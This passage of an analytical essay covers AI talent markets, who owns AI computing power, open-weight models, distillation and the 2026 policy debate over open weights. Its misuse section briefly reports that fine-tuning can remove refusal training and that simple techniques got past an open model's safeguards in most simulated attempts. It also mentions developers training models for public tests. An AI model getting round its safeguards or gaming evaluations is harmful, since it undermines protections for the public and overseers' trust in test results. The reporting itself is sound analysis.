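Companies now offer a few AI researchers extraordinary amounts of money. In 2018 The New York Times reported that some top AI researchers were earning more than $1 million a year, which Rock cites to show how scarce they were. According to *AI Spillover is Different* (Wang, Feng and Sun, 2025), Meta reportedly offered leading researchers packages worth $200 million to $500 million in 2025. Such offers usually pay out over several years, but even the smallest, spread over four years, would come to $50 million a year. These offers are no guide to ordinary salaries.

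The high pay for people with these abilities suggests that free frameworks haven't made them common. Pay may be high partly because a single improvement can affect a company's whole system. If a company spends $5 billion a year on training and running models, a researcher who makes that work 2% more efficient saves it $100 million a year. Investors also seem to think that individuals matter. When Andrew Ng left his job as chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu in 2017, its market value dropped by about $1.5 billion.

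Less exceptional staff have fared worse. Meta laid off more than 600 people from its AI division in October 2025, months after the reported offers. Stanford HAI reports that employment among the youngest American software developers has declined since 2024, and that the number of undergraduates studying computer science at four-year universities fell by 11% between 2024 and 2025. These declines show that demand for top researchers can grow while the market for beginners weakens. They aren't evidence that free frameworks produced too many programmers, because AI tools that write code may have caused much of the drop.

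### Which companies and countries have the talent

No public register shows how many people at each company could train a leading model, but highly cited papers give a partial indication. In 2024, Stanford University and Google each contributed to seven of the 100 most cited papers, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Microsoft each contributed to five, so this research was not confined to one or two organisations.

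The United States contributed to 64 of the top 100 papers in 2021 and 46 in 2024, while China went from 33 to 41. A paper with authors in both countries counts for both. India contributes to far fewer of the top papers than either country, even though Stanford HAI finds AI skills on Indian LinkedIn profiles at almost three times the global average, the highest rate of any country it ranks.

The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, according to Stark Insider (2026), and Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) concludes that the country is finding it harder to attract top talent. But the United States still keeps most of the people it trains. Non-residents earned 55% of its PhDs related to AI software in 2024. CRA found that, among all 2025 computing PhD graduates in the United States whose location is known, about 93% took a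 first job in the country.

AI workers take knowledge with them when they change companies. Wang and colleagues traced their moves among more than 16,000 American companies between 2010 and 2023. Companies became more productive when they hired from others that had invested heavily in AI, and the effect was two to three times as large as for older kinds of information technology. But it was strong only if the previous employer had few layers of management and experimented a lot. Workers from such places had apparently learned how to fit a model to a business's own data and customers. Companies could get that experience only by hiring people who had it, even though TensorFlow's code was free to everyone.

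### What the frameworks caused

The prediction about skills was right. Far more people can now build something with AI than in 2015, and they work in many more occupations. TensorFlow very likely sped this up, since people adopted it quickly and the listing of deep-learning skills rose sharply at the same time. But Torch, Theano and Caffe were already free, and PyTorch soon worked at least as well for many users. Without Google's release, many of the same people would probably have learned the same things somewhat later.

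The prediction about top talent mostly failed. Companies, not universities, make almost all the notable models, and they compete for a small number of people with pay that few other employers could afford. But China's share of the most influential research has grown, and some of today's leading developers, including Anthropic and DeepSeek, did not exist in 2015. Top researchers have spread to more countries and to some new companies, but not to most of the organisations that use AI.

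Industry was already hiring most new AI PhDs before TensorFlow came out, so free frameworks did not start this concentration, though they may have added to it. If Rock is right, abundant practitioners raise the value of companies that already own good data and systems, and those companies can then pay more for the few people whose skills remain scarce. Rock's study doesn't test that second step. Companies also attract researchers with computing power, because training a very large model takes far more of it than a university can usually provide.

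## What happened to computing power

The optimists of 2015 also implied that computing power would spread, giving more people the ability to make leading AI systems. The world now has vastly more computing power for AI than it did then, and anyone can rent some by the hour. But a few companies own most of it, and the price of training a leading model has risen far beyond what most organisations can pay.

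### Who owns the chips

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to the research group Epoch AI. Google alone held about a quarter, equivalent to around five million Nvidia H100 processors. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes the equivalent of almost four million H100s to Google's own TPUs.

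There is no public register of AI chips, so Epoch AI estimates how many each manufacturer has sold from the manufacturer's revenue and typical prices, then divides them among buyers. Nvidia has said that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue, and financial analysts have estimated how much each one buys. Epoch AI checks those estimates against the customers' own spending. It then converts every chip into H100s by comparing top speeds at one kind of arithmetic, so a million chips that are 2.3 times as fast as an H100 count as 2.3 million H100s.

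This measure ignores memory and the connections between chips, which also affect real performance. The split among buyers is partly guesswork because few recent analysts' estimates were available for 2025. A shorter post by Epoch AI gives the five companies' share as about two-thirds, up from about 60%, so the rise looks more reliable than the exact level. The figures start in early 2024, so they can't show how concentrated ownership was when Google released TensorFlow.

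No single company controls most of the world's computing power, as Bostrom expected. But five American companies own about 70% of it, so his assumption that it was fairly widely spread no longer holds.

### The cost of data centres and training

About a decade ago, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together invested $31 billion a year in buildings and equipment, according to Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026). They expect to invest $720–740 billion in 2026, according to a tally in Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Amazon plans about $220 billion, Alphabet $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. Not all of this is for AI, since Amazon's total includes warehouses.

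The four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Over twelve months, they had $62 billion in cash left after investment, 70% less than a year earlier, and Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more than they took in during the latest quarter. But according to Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, Microsoft's finance chief told analysts that demand still exceeded supply. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a newcomer would need about $38 billion upfront to own one large data centre drawing a gigawatt of power.

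Training costs have risen similarly. Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024) estimated that the cost of training the most demanding models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (likely range 2.0 to 2.9) and would pass $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continued. Chips and staff were the largest expenses, while energy made up only 2% to 6%. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the growth at 3.5-fold a year. This is consistent with its other figures, since the computation used to train leading language models grows fivefold a year and each dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computation as the year before, so the cost should rise about 3.4-fold.

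The most expensive training run with a public estimate cost less than $1 million a decade ago and hundreds of millions by July 2026, according to a chart by Poleg. The chart shows a tenfold rise since GPT-4 in 2023, or about a doubling each year. It may understate recent growth, because it covers only some models and leading developers now disclose little. The estimates also leave out failed experiments and earlier research, which probably used more of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 than its final training runs did.

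### Owning chips and using them

The companies that own the chips are often not the ones that train the best models. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the computing power they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much five leading developers were using in December 2025, for research, training and inference together:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% range | Where the chips come from |
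|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Its parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Its parent company, and some rented |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Mostly its own |

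Together the five developers were using the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s. Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of roughly 20 million by then, but some were still in boxes or half-built data centres. If new chips take three months to install, about 16 million were running and the five developers were using 38% of them. If installation takes six months, 12 million were running and the share was just over half. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) assumes the shorter delay and tentatively concludes that the five used less than half. Much of the rest is used to select advertisements and posts for Google's and Meta's users, or to serve smaller developers and companies that run open-weight models.

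The share has probably risen since. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. In 2025 OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled while the world's tripled. At those rates, two companies with a fifth of the total would have two-fifths in about two and a half years.

Microsoft promised in 2016 that renting would bring powerful computers to everyone. Renting let OpenAI and Anthropic reach the frontier without owning chips or data centres, but they still needed billions of dollars. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to use chips in the Memphis data centres of xAI, now SpaceXAI, a rival that had built them to train its own models. Anthropic could make more money with the chips than the company that had bought them.

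Companies that rent processors are also vulnerable to shortages. From the start of 2026 to late May, the hourly price of renting a processor rose by about 30%. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes an estimate that demand for models' output was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to supply it was growing only three- to fourfold. Companies that own scarce chips can keep them for their own models, and small developers have little to offer in exchange for access.

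### Universities and China

Universities have far less computing power than the leading AI companies. In 2024 Princeton announced that it was buying 300 H100 processors for AI research, a large purchase for a university. By the end of that year OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 386,000, nearly 1,300 times as many. A few hundred processors are enough to fine-tune a large model, study how it behaves or train a small one, but far too few to train a competitor to the large model.

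The gap between countries is also very large. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, less than any one of the five American hyperscalers, and their share had been falling. The figure leaves out smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rent abroad. By one estimate, more than 100,000 Nvidia chips were smuggled into China in 2024, but the gap is millions of chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which cost about $6.4 billion according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, has about 7% of the capacity of the largest American one.

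American export controls partly explain China's small share of the world's chips, and free software can't overcome them. But a country's output of models doesn't fall in proportion to its share of chips. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* counts 35 notable models from China in 2025 and 59 from the United States. China's developers may be using their chips more efficiently or renting more abroad, and a notable model need not be among the best. Even so, China's small share has evidently been enough for it to remain competitive.

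### Knowledge leaks, but machines don't

Azoulay and colleagues predicted in 2024 that a few large companies would control the industry even though its knowledge leaks. Patents protect large models poorly. Google published the transformer, the design behind most language models, in a paper anyone could read. Employees who change jobs also spread techniques that aren't in textbooks.

The release of the first LLaMA accidentally tested the theory. Meta planned to give the weights only to people who applied, but leaked copies were circulating online within about a week of applications opening. Within a month, developers had adapted the model to follow instructions and to run on ordinary computers. By the end of 2023, 30% of new language models from start-ups and academic groups were descended from LLaMA.

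Customers nevertheless kept adopting closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Azoulay and colleagues doubted that newcomers would get the other assets they need to compete, even if a giant deliberately released everything. They compared this to Android, whose free licence let many companies make phones but hasn't brought many new competitors in phone operating systems.

Two years later, the prediction looks right about the machines but less so about the newcomers, some of whom have done more than build applications. DeepSeek and Moonshot, both founded in 2023, train strong models of their own. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the leaders even though they own few chips. In Teece's terms, computing power turned out to be a fairly generic asset, which a company can rent if investors give it enough money. Raising capital is therefore a bigger barrier than the theory suggests, and not owning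 a data centre is a smaller one. Azoulay and colleagues did allow for an industry dominated by a few companies, some of them new, which is closer to what happened.

*Open (for Business)* (Widder, Whittaker and West, 2023) argues that "open" AI can strengthen the largest companies. A free framework can bring its owner cloud customers and unpaid help, and researchers who use it produce work that fits easily into the owner's products. Companies also ask lawmakers for exemptions from regulation, arguing that openness already gives everyone access to AI.

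According to this account, even the most open projects usually depend on large companies for computing power. EleutherAI, a non-profit that published its models, data and training details, used Amazon's cloud through deals its corporate sponsors had made.

This is two claims. The first, that openness doesn't share out computing power, is hard to dispute. The second, that openness adds to the big companies' power, needs evidence that they would be weaker without it. *Open (for Business)* gives reasons to expect that effect but doesn't measure it.

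### Did free frameworks add to the concentration?

The popularity of a company's framework does not seem to explain how many customers its data centres attract. Meta owned PyTorch, the most popular framework, but as Epoch AI points out, it had no cloud business to lead users to. Amazon and Microsoft built enormous cloud businesses without owning a leading framework. Google has the largest fleet of chips, but it needs much of it for its own products and would have needed those chips even if no outsider had used TensorFlow.

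Free frameworks could still have added to concentration indirectly. They complement processors, so they presumably increased demand for chips, and in a shortage the richest buyers get most of the supply. They also sped up the research that produced large models. Neither effect depends on who owns the framework, and nobody has measured either.

The growth of the models themselves is a better explanation, partly because the timing fits. Nvidia's AI sales more than quadrupled in 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared and more than seven years after Google released TensorFlow. The hyperscalers' investment has quadrupled since GPT-4 came out in March 2023. Each year, the computation needed to train a leading language model grows fivefold, while the total computing power of the chips sold per quarter grows only 2.5-fold. A developer that wants to keep up must therefore take a growing share of the new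 supply.

Biology offers a rough comparison. In 2021, an academic group released RoseTTAFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, soon after DeepMind's AlphaFold. Azoulay and colleagues point out that universities could still afford the computing power needed for leading work in that field. Biologists and language researchers could use the same free frameworks, but only the language researchers had to spend many millions of dollars on training. This is only one case, and biologists also had the advantage of a large public collection of protein structures to train on.

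Nvidia's software is another possible cause. When a programmer trains a model in PyTorch on Nvidia chips, PyTorch passes the work to CUDA, which Nvidia owns and which runs only on Nvidia chips. Widder and colleagues found that most training relied on CUDA in 2023. OpenAI had released a free alternative called Triton, but at the time it too worked only on Nvidia chips. Poor software can seriously handicap rival chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips when they can get them.

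CUDA helps explain why so many buyers choose Nvidia, but not why five of them own so much computing power. Nvidia sells to thousands of other customers and gets only a little over half of its data-centre revenue from the hyperscalers. The five companies' share of all computing power is higher partly because Google and Amazon also make chips for their own data centres. Without Google's TPUs, it would be about 64% instead of 71%.

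Weakening Nvidia would not necessarily spread computing power more widely. Chip makers' work on PyTorch makes it easier to do without CUDA, but the companies best able to design an alternative chip already own the most computing power. If they replace Nvidia's chips with their own, Nvidia loses some of its influence, but ownership of computing power becomes more concentrated. Google's recent move to sell TPUs to outside companies could make ownership less concentrated, if enough buyers can afford them.

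Free frameworks may have slowed concentration among developers. Without them, each new company would have had to write its own system before it trained anything, or use weaker tools, which would have given Google and Meta a further advantage. A start-up with PyTorch can spend the money it saves on processors. The frameworks probably had little effect on who owns the chips, but made it somewhat easier for new companies to compete if they could already pay for computing power.

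### Public computing programmes

Governments can give researchers computing power directly. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that funding agencies negotiate large contracts with technology companies and share the capacity among universities and start-ups. They compare this with what America's National Institutes of Health did in the late 1990s, when it negotiated terms that let academics use genetically modified mice from DuPont and the Jackson Laboratory. An American project, the National Deep Inference Fabric, already lets researchers run experiments remotely on large open-weight models.

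Such contracts let more people use chips without spreading ownership of them. Widder and colleagues observe that publicly funded computing for AI usually comes from the hyperscalers, so public money meant to reduce dependence on them becomes their revenue. They cite one exception, a supercomputer owned by the French government called Jean Zay, on which an international group of researchers trained the open language model BLOOM.

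Public funding for academic computing is small beside private investment. In 2023 an American government task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years on a National AI Research Resource, which would give academics computing power and data. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together invested about that much every 27 hours in the third quarter of 2026. A pilot of the resource opened in January 2024, using computing power that government agencies and companies contributed.

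The European Union has a larger plan, set out in 2025, to raise €20 billion, some of it from private investors, for up to five "AI gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. That is well short of the $38 billion cost of a single one-gigawatt data centre. If each chip were as fast as Google's seventh-generation TPU, all five sites together would have the computing power of about 1.15 million H100s, less than a quarter of what Google owned at the end of 2025.

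That would still be a great deal of computing power for European researchers and start-ups. Epoch AI estimates that a million H100s could train dozens of models the size of GPT-4 at once. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, and at the rate training computation has been growing, a leading model of 2026 takes more than a hundred times as much.

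## How far open weights spread capability

Groups that can't afford to train a leading model can still download one if a developer publishes the weights. Unlike a framework, the weights contain the result of the training, so users don't have to repeat it.

Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about 5.8 trillion trillion arithmetic operations to train Kimi K2.5, which it released in January 2026. A single H100 chip running at 40% of its top speed would need about 460 years to do that, but anyone with a fast connection can download the weights within hours.

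The weights also reflect the expertise of Moonshot's staff, who chose the training data and discarded methods that failed. But users can't work out those choices from the weights, so they don't learn how to make the next model by downloading this one.

### The arguments of July and August 2026

When the White House floated its ban on Chinese models in July 2026, companies began arguing publicly about how open weights affect everyone else. On 22 July, Axios's *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open-weight models. Two days later, Jensen Huang posted *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, the letter against restrictions.

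The letter had 25 signatories at launch, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face, the French developer Mistral and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, noted that the leading closed developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, were missing and would gain the most from a crackdown. OpenAI had signed by the next day, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*, and Google had signed by 27 July. The August version also lists Amazon, AMD, Intel and SpaceX, but not Anthropic. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credits Microsoft with shepherding the letter.

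OpenAI could sign the letter without taking back its warnings, because the letter concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". It mainly argues that open weights let a small company or a university use an advanced model without paying to train its own, and that competition keeps the gains from AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands".

Zuckerberg made a broader argument on 10 August in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He expects AI to be far more capable than people within a few years, and thinks the main danger is that only a few institutions will control it. He writes that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when in the wrong, but if everybody had one, justice would be fairer than it is today. He concludes that "we should distribute it widely".

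Zuckerberg wants to distribute AI mostly through a personal assistant that Meta would run for billions of people, rather than through open weights. The assistant would have a free version, and an auction would set the price for people who want more computing power. Like Microsoft in 2016, Meta would give people access to AI but keep the machines that run it. Open models play a smaller part in the plan, mainly as a check on centralization.

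Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained on the company's website why it did not sign the letter. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and accepts that they widen access and give customers more control. Anthropic has never advocated a ban, he writes, because it would protect American AI companies from competition but do nothing about misuse, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wants the government to keep powerful chips out of China, stop large-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

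The signatories also claim that broad access helps people defend themselves against misuse. Amodei thinks it "at least as likely" that the opposite is true, and wants testing before release to settle the matter.

All these companies have money at stake. Axios pointed out that closed developers stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open models, and Shepard (2026) noted that wider use of open models could increase Nvidia's chip sales. But nobody in the dispute denies that open weights spread some capability. How much depends on how good the free models are, who uses them and what those users still lack.

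### How far behind the best open models are

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached each major open-weight model's score. The scores come from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale.

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score of any model, 368. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337, a score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model was Amazon's Ergo, which scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Amazon had published Ergo's weights two days before, although the head of its cloud business had said in 2025 that he wouldn't give away a model that cost billions to build.

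Open models' lag grows by a day each day until a better open model comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. Suppose a new open leader appears every 100 days and is always 64 days behind at release. The lag rises from 64 days to 164 before falling again, and averages 114. Figures for the day of release therefore understate how far behind open models usually are.

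Epoch AI, using an index that combines many tests, estimates that open models lag closed ones by an average of about four months in 2026. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Mozilla, which supports open models and signed the letter, reports a similar result. It uses data from METR, which measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares models on 17 tests and separates the tests with public questions from those with secret ones.

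| Basis of comparison | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index, 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Length of task a model can complete, Mozilla's estimate | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Nine tests with public questions | 4–6 months |
| Eight tests with secret questions | 8–10 months |

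The difference between results on public and secret tests suggests that the shorter estimates understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. Developers can train their models for a public test, and its questions may end up in the training data by accident. Both are less likely with a secret test. By the LessWrong post's measures, the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1.

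Practical work may be harder for open-weight models than the indexes suggest. Epoch AI gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Epoch AI found that closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, but open-weight models struggled even with those. The test was small, and each model attempted each task only once.

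None of the estimates is precise. Epoch AI puts the average gap on its index at 8 points, but its range for a single model can be wider, such as 148 to 159 for Kimi K2.6. Raschka notes that closed developers may also have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, which would make the true lag longer.

How much the lag matters depends on how long the task is. Mozilla estimates that the length of the tasks closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, a lag of 4.4 months means the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open one can (2^(4.4/5.5)). If the closed model can do 12 hours of work, the open one can do about seven. A company whose tasks take three hours may notice little difference, but a company whose tasks take ten hours will probably notice one.

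Zuckerberg says "even a two-month advantage" is "incredibly valuable", because people always want the most advanced model they can get at a given price. By that standard, a lag of three or four months is large. Interconnects, a newsletter by the researcher Nathan Lambert, describes open models as always catching up. Once an open model can do a task, the cost of that task drops sharply, but by then the best closed models can do more valuable ones.

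Open models have moved much closer to closed models since 2023. SemiAnalysis compared the two on tests from each period, counting the best result on each test as 100. The largest Llama 2 model scored 39.9 against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. In December 2024, DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 against 95.5 for GPT-4o.

It is less clear whether the gap is still closing. Mozilla estimates that the length of tasks open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, and if open and closed models both kept improving at their current rates, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag has risen from three months to four in 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at release, a shorter lag than Kimi K3's 95 days or R1's 130, but only slightly shorter than Llama 3.1's 71 days in 2024.

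### Distillation

Open-weight developers stay fairly close to the frontier with much less computing power than their closed rivals. On Epoch AI's index, Kimi K2.5 scored 148 and GPT-5, which came out about six months earlier, scored 150. GPT-5 may have taken 11 times as much computation to train as Kimi K2.5, although Epoch AI labels its GPT-5 figure speculative. Later developers can use published research and better methods, and they can train on the leading models' outputs, which is called distillation.

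A developer distils a stronger model by sending it many questions and collecting the answers, often with the reasoning steps. The developer may discard wrong answers, and then trains its own model to produce the rest.

Training a weak model on a stronger model's answers saves computation because the stronger model has already learned how to find good ones. Suppose the weak model solves a hard type of problem once in 1,000 attempts. To train it on its own successes, its developer must run about 1,000 attempts for each good example. A stronger model that solves the same problem half the time needs only about two. The weak model can then learn from thousands of good examples for the computation that would otherwise have produced a handful.

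Companies often distil their own models, as Google does to make Gemma and Meta did to make Muse Glimmer, but distilling another company's models is disputed. In July 2026 the White House accused Moonshot of large-scale theft from American companies, including Anthropic, to build its models. OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied the US government for help against large-scale distillation, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026).

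Amodei's case is mainly about national security. Distillation lets Chinese developers build better models than their supply of chips would otherwise allow, so it partly defeats the export controls. He thinks distillation can bring them within a few months of the American frontier but can't take them past it. He doesn't estimate how much of their progress comes from distillation and how much from their own research.

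The July letter describes distillation as a normal technique and warns against "sweeping restrictions" on it. It also acknowledges that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" are a real problem, and says specific laws and contracts should deal with them. Amodei says he agrees with that part. Zuckerberg goes further than either and defends distillation as a principle, arguing that American open models can't lead without it.

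The law firm Mishcon de Reya finds the complaint hard to understand coming from an industry that has itself been sued for training on allegedly pirated books. The comparison weakens the closed developers' claim to be the injured party, but Amodei's point about chips would hold whoever owned the training data.

Distillation lets a rival learn from a closed model's outputs without seeing its weights, so a company that sells access to the model also supplies material for training competing ones. In Teece's terms, even closed developers have only partial appropriability. If governments or developers stopped large-scale distillation, open-weight models would probably fall further behind closed ones, and their users would wait longer for improvements.

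### Who downloads open models

In the summer of 2026, Hugging Face published counts of the models on its site. CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) and Constellation Research reported the following totals for the three largest families, with downloads covering 2026 up to the report:

| Developer | Downloads in 2026 | Models derived from its models |
|---|---|---|
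| Alibaba (Qwen) | about 2,045 million | 151,448 |
| Google | about 418 million | 82,506 |
| Meta | about 227 million | about 58,000 |

The last figure follows from Hugging Face's statement that Qwen has 2.6 times as many derivatives as Meta's models. Developers were adding 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day. Alibaba reports higher totals of more than 3 billion downloads and 300,000 derivatives (Fortune, 2026). Its download total includes other sites, such as China's ModelScope.

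Downloads are a poor measure of use. One company may download a model once and serve a million customers with it, while another's automated system may download the same file every day for testing. A derivative can be a serious product, a student's exercise or a compressed copy. Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, reported from the same study that 85.6% of the models on Hugging Face had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and that 1.5% of models accounted for 99.2% of all downloads.

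Most of the downloads are also of models well below the frontier. theCUBE Research reports that, among models of known size, those with fewer than a billion parameters received 83% of all downloads ever made, and those with more than 100 billion received about 1%. The small models are useful for jobs such as sorting or searching text, but they can't do what people expect from a leading assistant. So the billions of downloads show that developers use open models widely, but they are a poor measure of how many people run the best ones.

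Download figures by country mostly show where the models were made. Chinese models received 44.2% of downloads in 2025 and American models 27.9%, according to The Decoder, which counted only downloads in a model's first year. Hugging Face (2026) puts the Chinese share over roughly the same period at 41%. The American share was over 60% at the end of 2022. If an American hospital downloads Qwen, it adds to the Chinese total, so these figures don't measure how many people in each country use open models.

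Fortune (2026) reported in August that American businesses were starting to adopt Chinese open models, and an investor at Backed VC told the magazine that large companies were changing how they approached them. Airbnb's use of Qwen and Cursor's use of Kimi are examples. Hugging Face found that most American open models with more than 100 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones. Some were fine-tuned, but others were only compressed or converted to run on particular chips.

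Mozilla describes projects that bring useful abilities to people whom large companies had little reason to serve. A broadcaster in northern New Zealand is building speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. The licence keeps the recordings with the communities that made them. In East Africa, farmers can point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal, because the model is small enough to run on the phone. These projects don't need a model close to the frontier, which is partly why they are affordable.

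### Running the largest models

Meta's Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, and a computer has to store all of them in fast memory to run the model at a reasonable speed. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. The number of processors a user needs depends on how precisely the computer stores each weight:

| Storage for each weight | Memory for the weights | H100s needed for the weights alone |
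|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 1,632 gigabytes | 21 |
| 8 bits | 816 gigabytes | 11 |
| 4 bits | 408 gigabytes | 6 |

Storing weights less precisely saves memory but usually makes the model somewhat worse. The computer also needs memory for the text it is processing, so even the 4-bit version would realistically take a standard server with eight H100s. At the retail price implied by Meta's 2024 order of H100s, the processors alone would cost about $230,000.

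Muse Spark Open uses only 42 billion parameters at a time, about 5% of the total. This greatly reduces the arithmetic needed for each word but hardly reduces the memory, because the next word may need a different 5%. Some Chinese models are much larger. The largest of early 2026 had 2.78 trillion parameters, which would need 18 H100s even at 4 bits per parameter.

A large company or university can afford such a server, but most small firms and individuals can't. Those who can't can pay a hosting company to run the model, or run a smaller model such as Muse Glimmer on a personal computer. Hosting is better than depending on a closed model, because the customer can move to another host that runs the same weights if the first one raises its price or shuts down. But as with a closed model, the customer is renting and sends its data to somebody else's machines.

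People with the same weights don't necessarily get the same ability from them. An organisation with thousands of processors can run many copies at once, or let the model work on a hard problem for much longer. Zuckerberg relies on this when he argues that the police and armed forces will stay ahead of criminals because they will have "more compute to generate significantly more intelligence from the same models". The same reasoning applies to his superintelligent lawyers. If both sides in a court case have the same model, the side that can pay for more computing may still have the better lawyer.

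### Misuse

Attackers can download open-weight models as cheaply as anyone else. The developer can't see what they do with a model and can't withdraw it if they use it to cause harm. Even if the developer has trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, a user can often undo that training by fine-tuning.

Sometimes an attacker needs much less effort than that. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested an open-weight model from Z.ai that can carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. In simulations, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but they acknowledge that GLM-5.3's abilities can help people secure their own systems.

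Zuckerberg argues that widely used open-source software has proved more secure because more people can find its faults. His argument applies to software that AI models help to inspect, but less well to the models themselves, since nobody can read their weights like code and the developer can't patch copies already in use. Amodei doubts that defenders will benefit more than attackers in every field, and worries particularly about biology, where an attack could be much quicker to prepare than a defence.

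Open models' lag behind the frontier gives defenders some time. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, its first model with hacking skills comparable to GLM-5.3's, to selected organisations. They used it to find more than 10,000 weaknesses in important software. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 four months later, in August. Four months is useful for fixing software, but probably too short to protect every organisation that is slow to update. Anything that brings open models closer to the frontier, including distillation, shortens both the time defenders have and the wait for legitimate users.

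### Who makes the next model

Users of open-weight models depend on a few developers for improvements. According to Hugging Face's summer report, the largest and most capable open model came from a Chinese laboratory in almost every month of 2026. In five of the first seven months, the largest original American release had fewer than 130 billion parameters. In the other two, the largest were Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 561 billion, and Inkling, from the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, with 952 billion. Meta and Amazon have since added large models, so users now have more choice.

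The main suppliers of open weights can still decide to restrict their newer models. Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed in November, and Moonshot tightened its licence for Kimi K3. Users can keep running the copies they have, but if closed models improve as quickly as Mozilla estimates, the tasks those models can handle will become more than four times as long in a year.

Users can improve their copy of an open model by training it further. Cursor did this with Kimi to make Composer 2, and a company with good data on one kind of work can sometimes do the same for much less than the cost of a new model. This ability falls between using AI and making it, which people confused in 2015. A company can make a specialised model without being able to make the general one underneath it, but it has to start again from someone else's release whenever it wants a better base.

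Open weights alone are not enough to repeat the original training. Mozilla looked at 16 notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data required by the standard definition of open source. Some smaller laboratories publish their data and code. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, cites OLMo, from the research institute Ai2, and EleutherAI's Pythia as examples, and notes that Nvidia releases much of the data behind Nemotron. A Swiss public consortium has also published the weights, data and training code of a national model trained on public supercomputers. Researchers can study and rebuild these models in a way they can't with Kimi or Muse Spark, but most would need far more computing power than they have to match the frontier.

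Closed developers have another advantage in building their next model, because they can see how customers use the current one. When a company runs Alibaba's Qwen on its own machines, Alibaba learns nothing from the conversations. Lambert's *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) suggests that closed laboratories may pull ahead in at least one technical area by training directly on users' feedback. He expects open models to spread through repetitive, automated work, where a cheap model that does one job reliably is enough. He thinks the long-term contest between open and closed models is mainly about economics, since developers need revenue from AI to attract the investment to build more.

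## Who collects the money and who saves it

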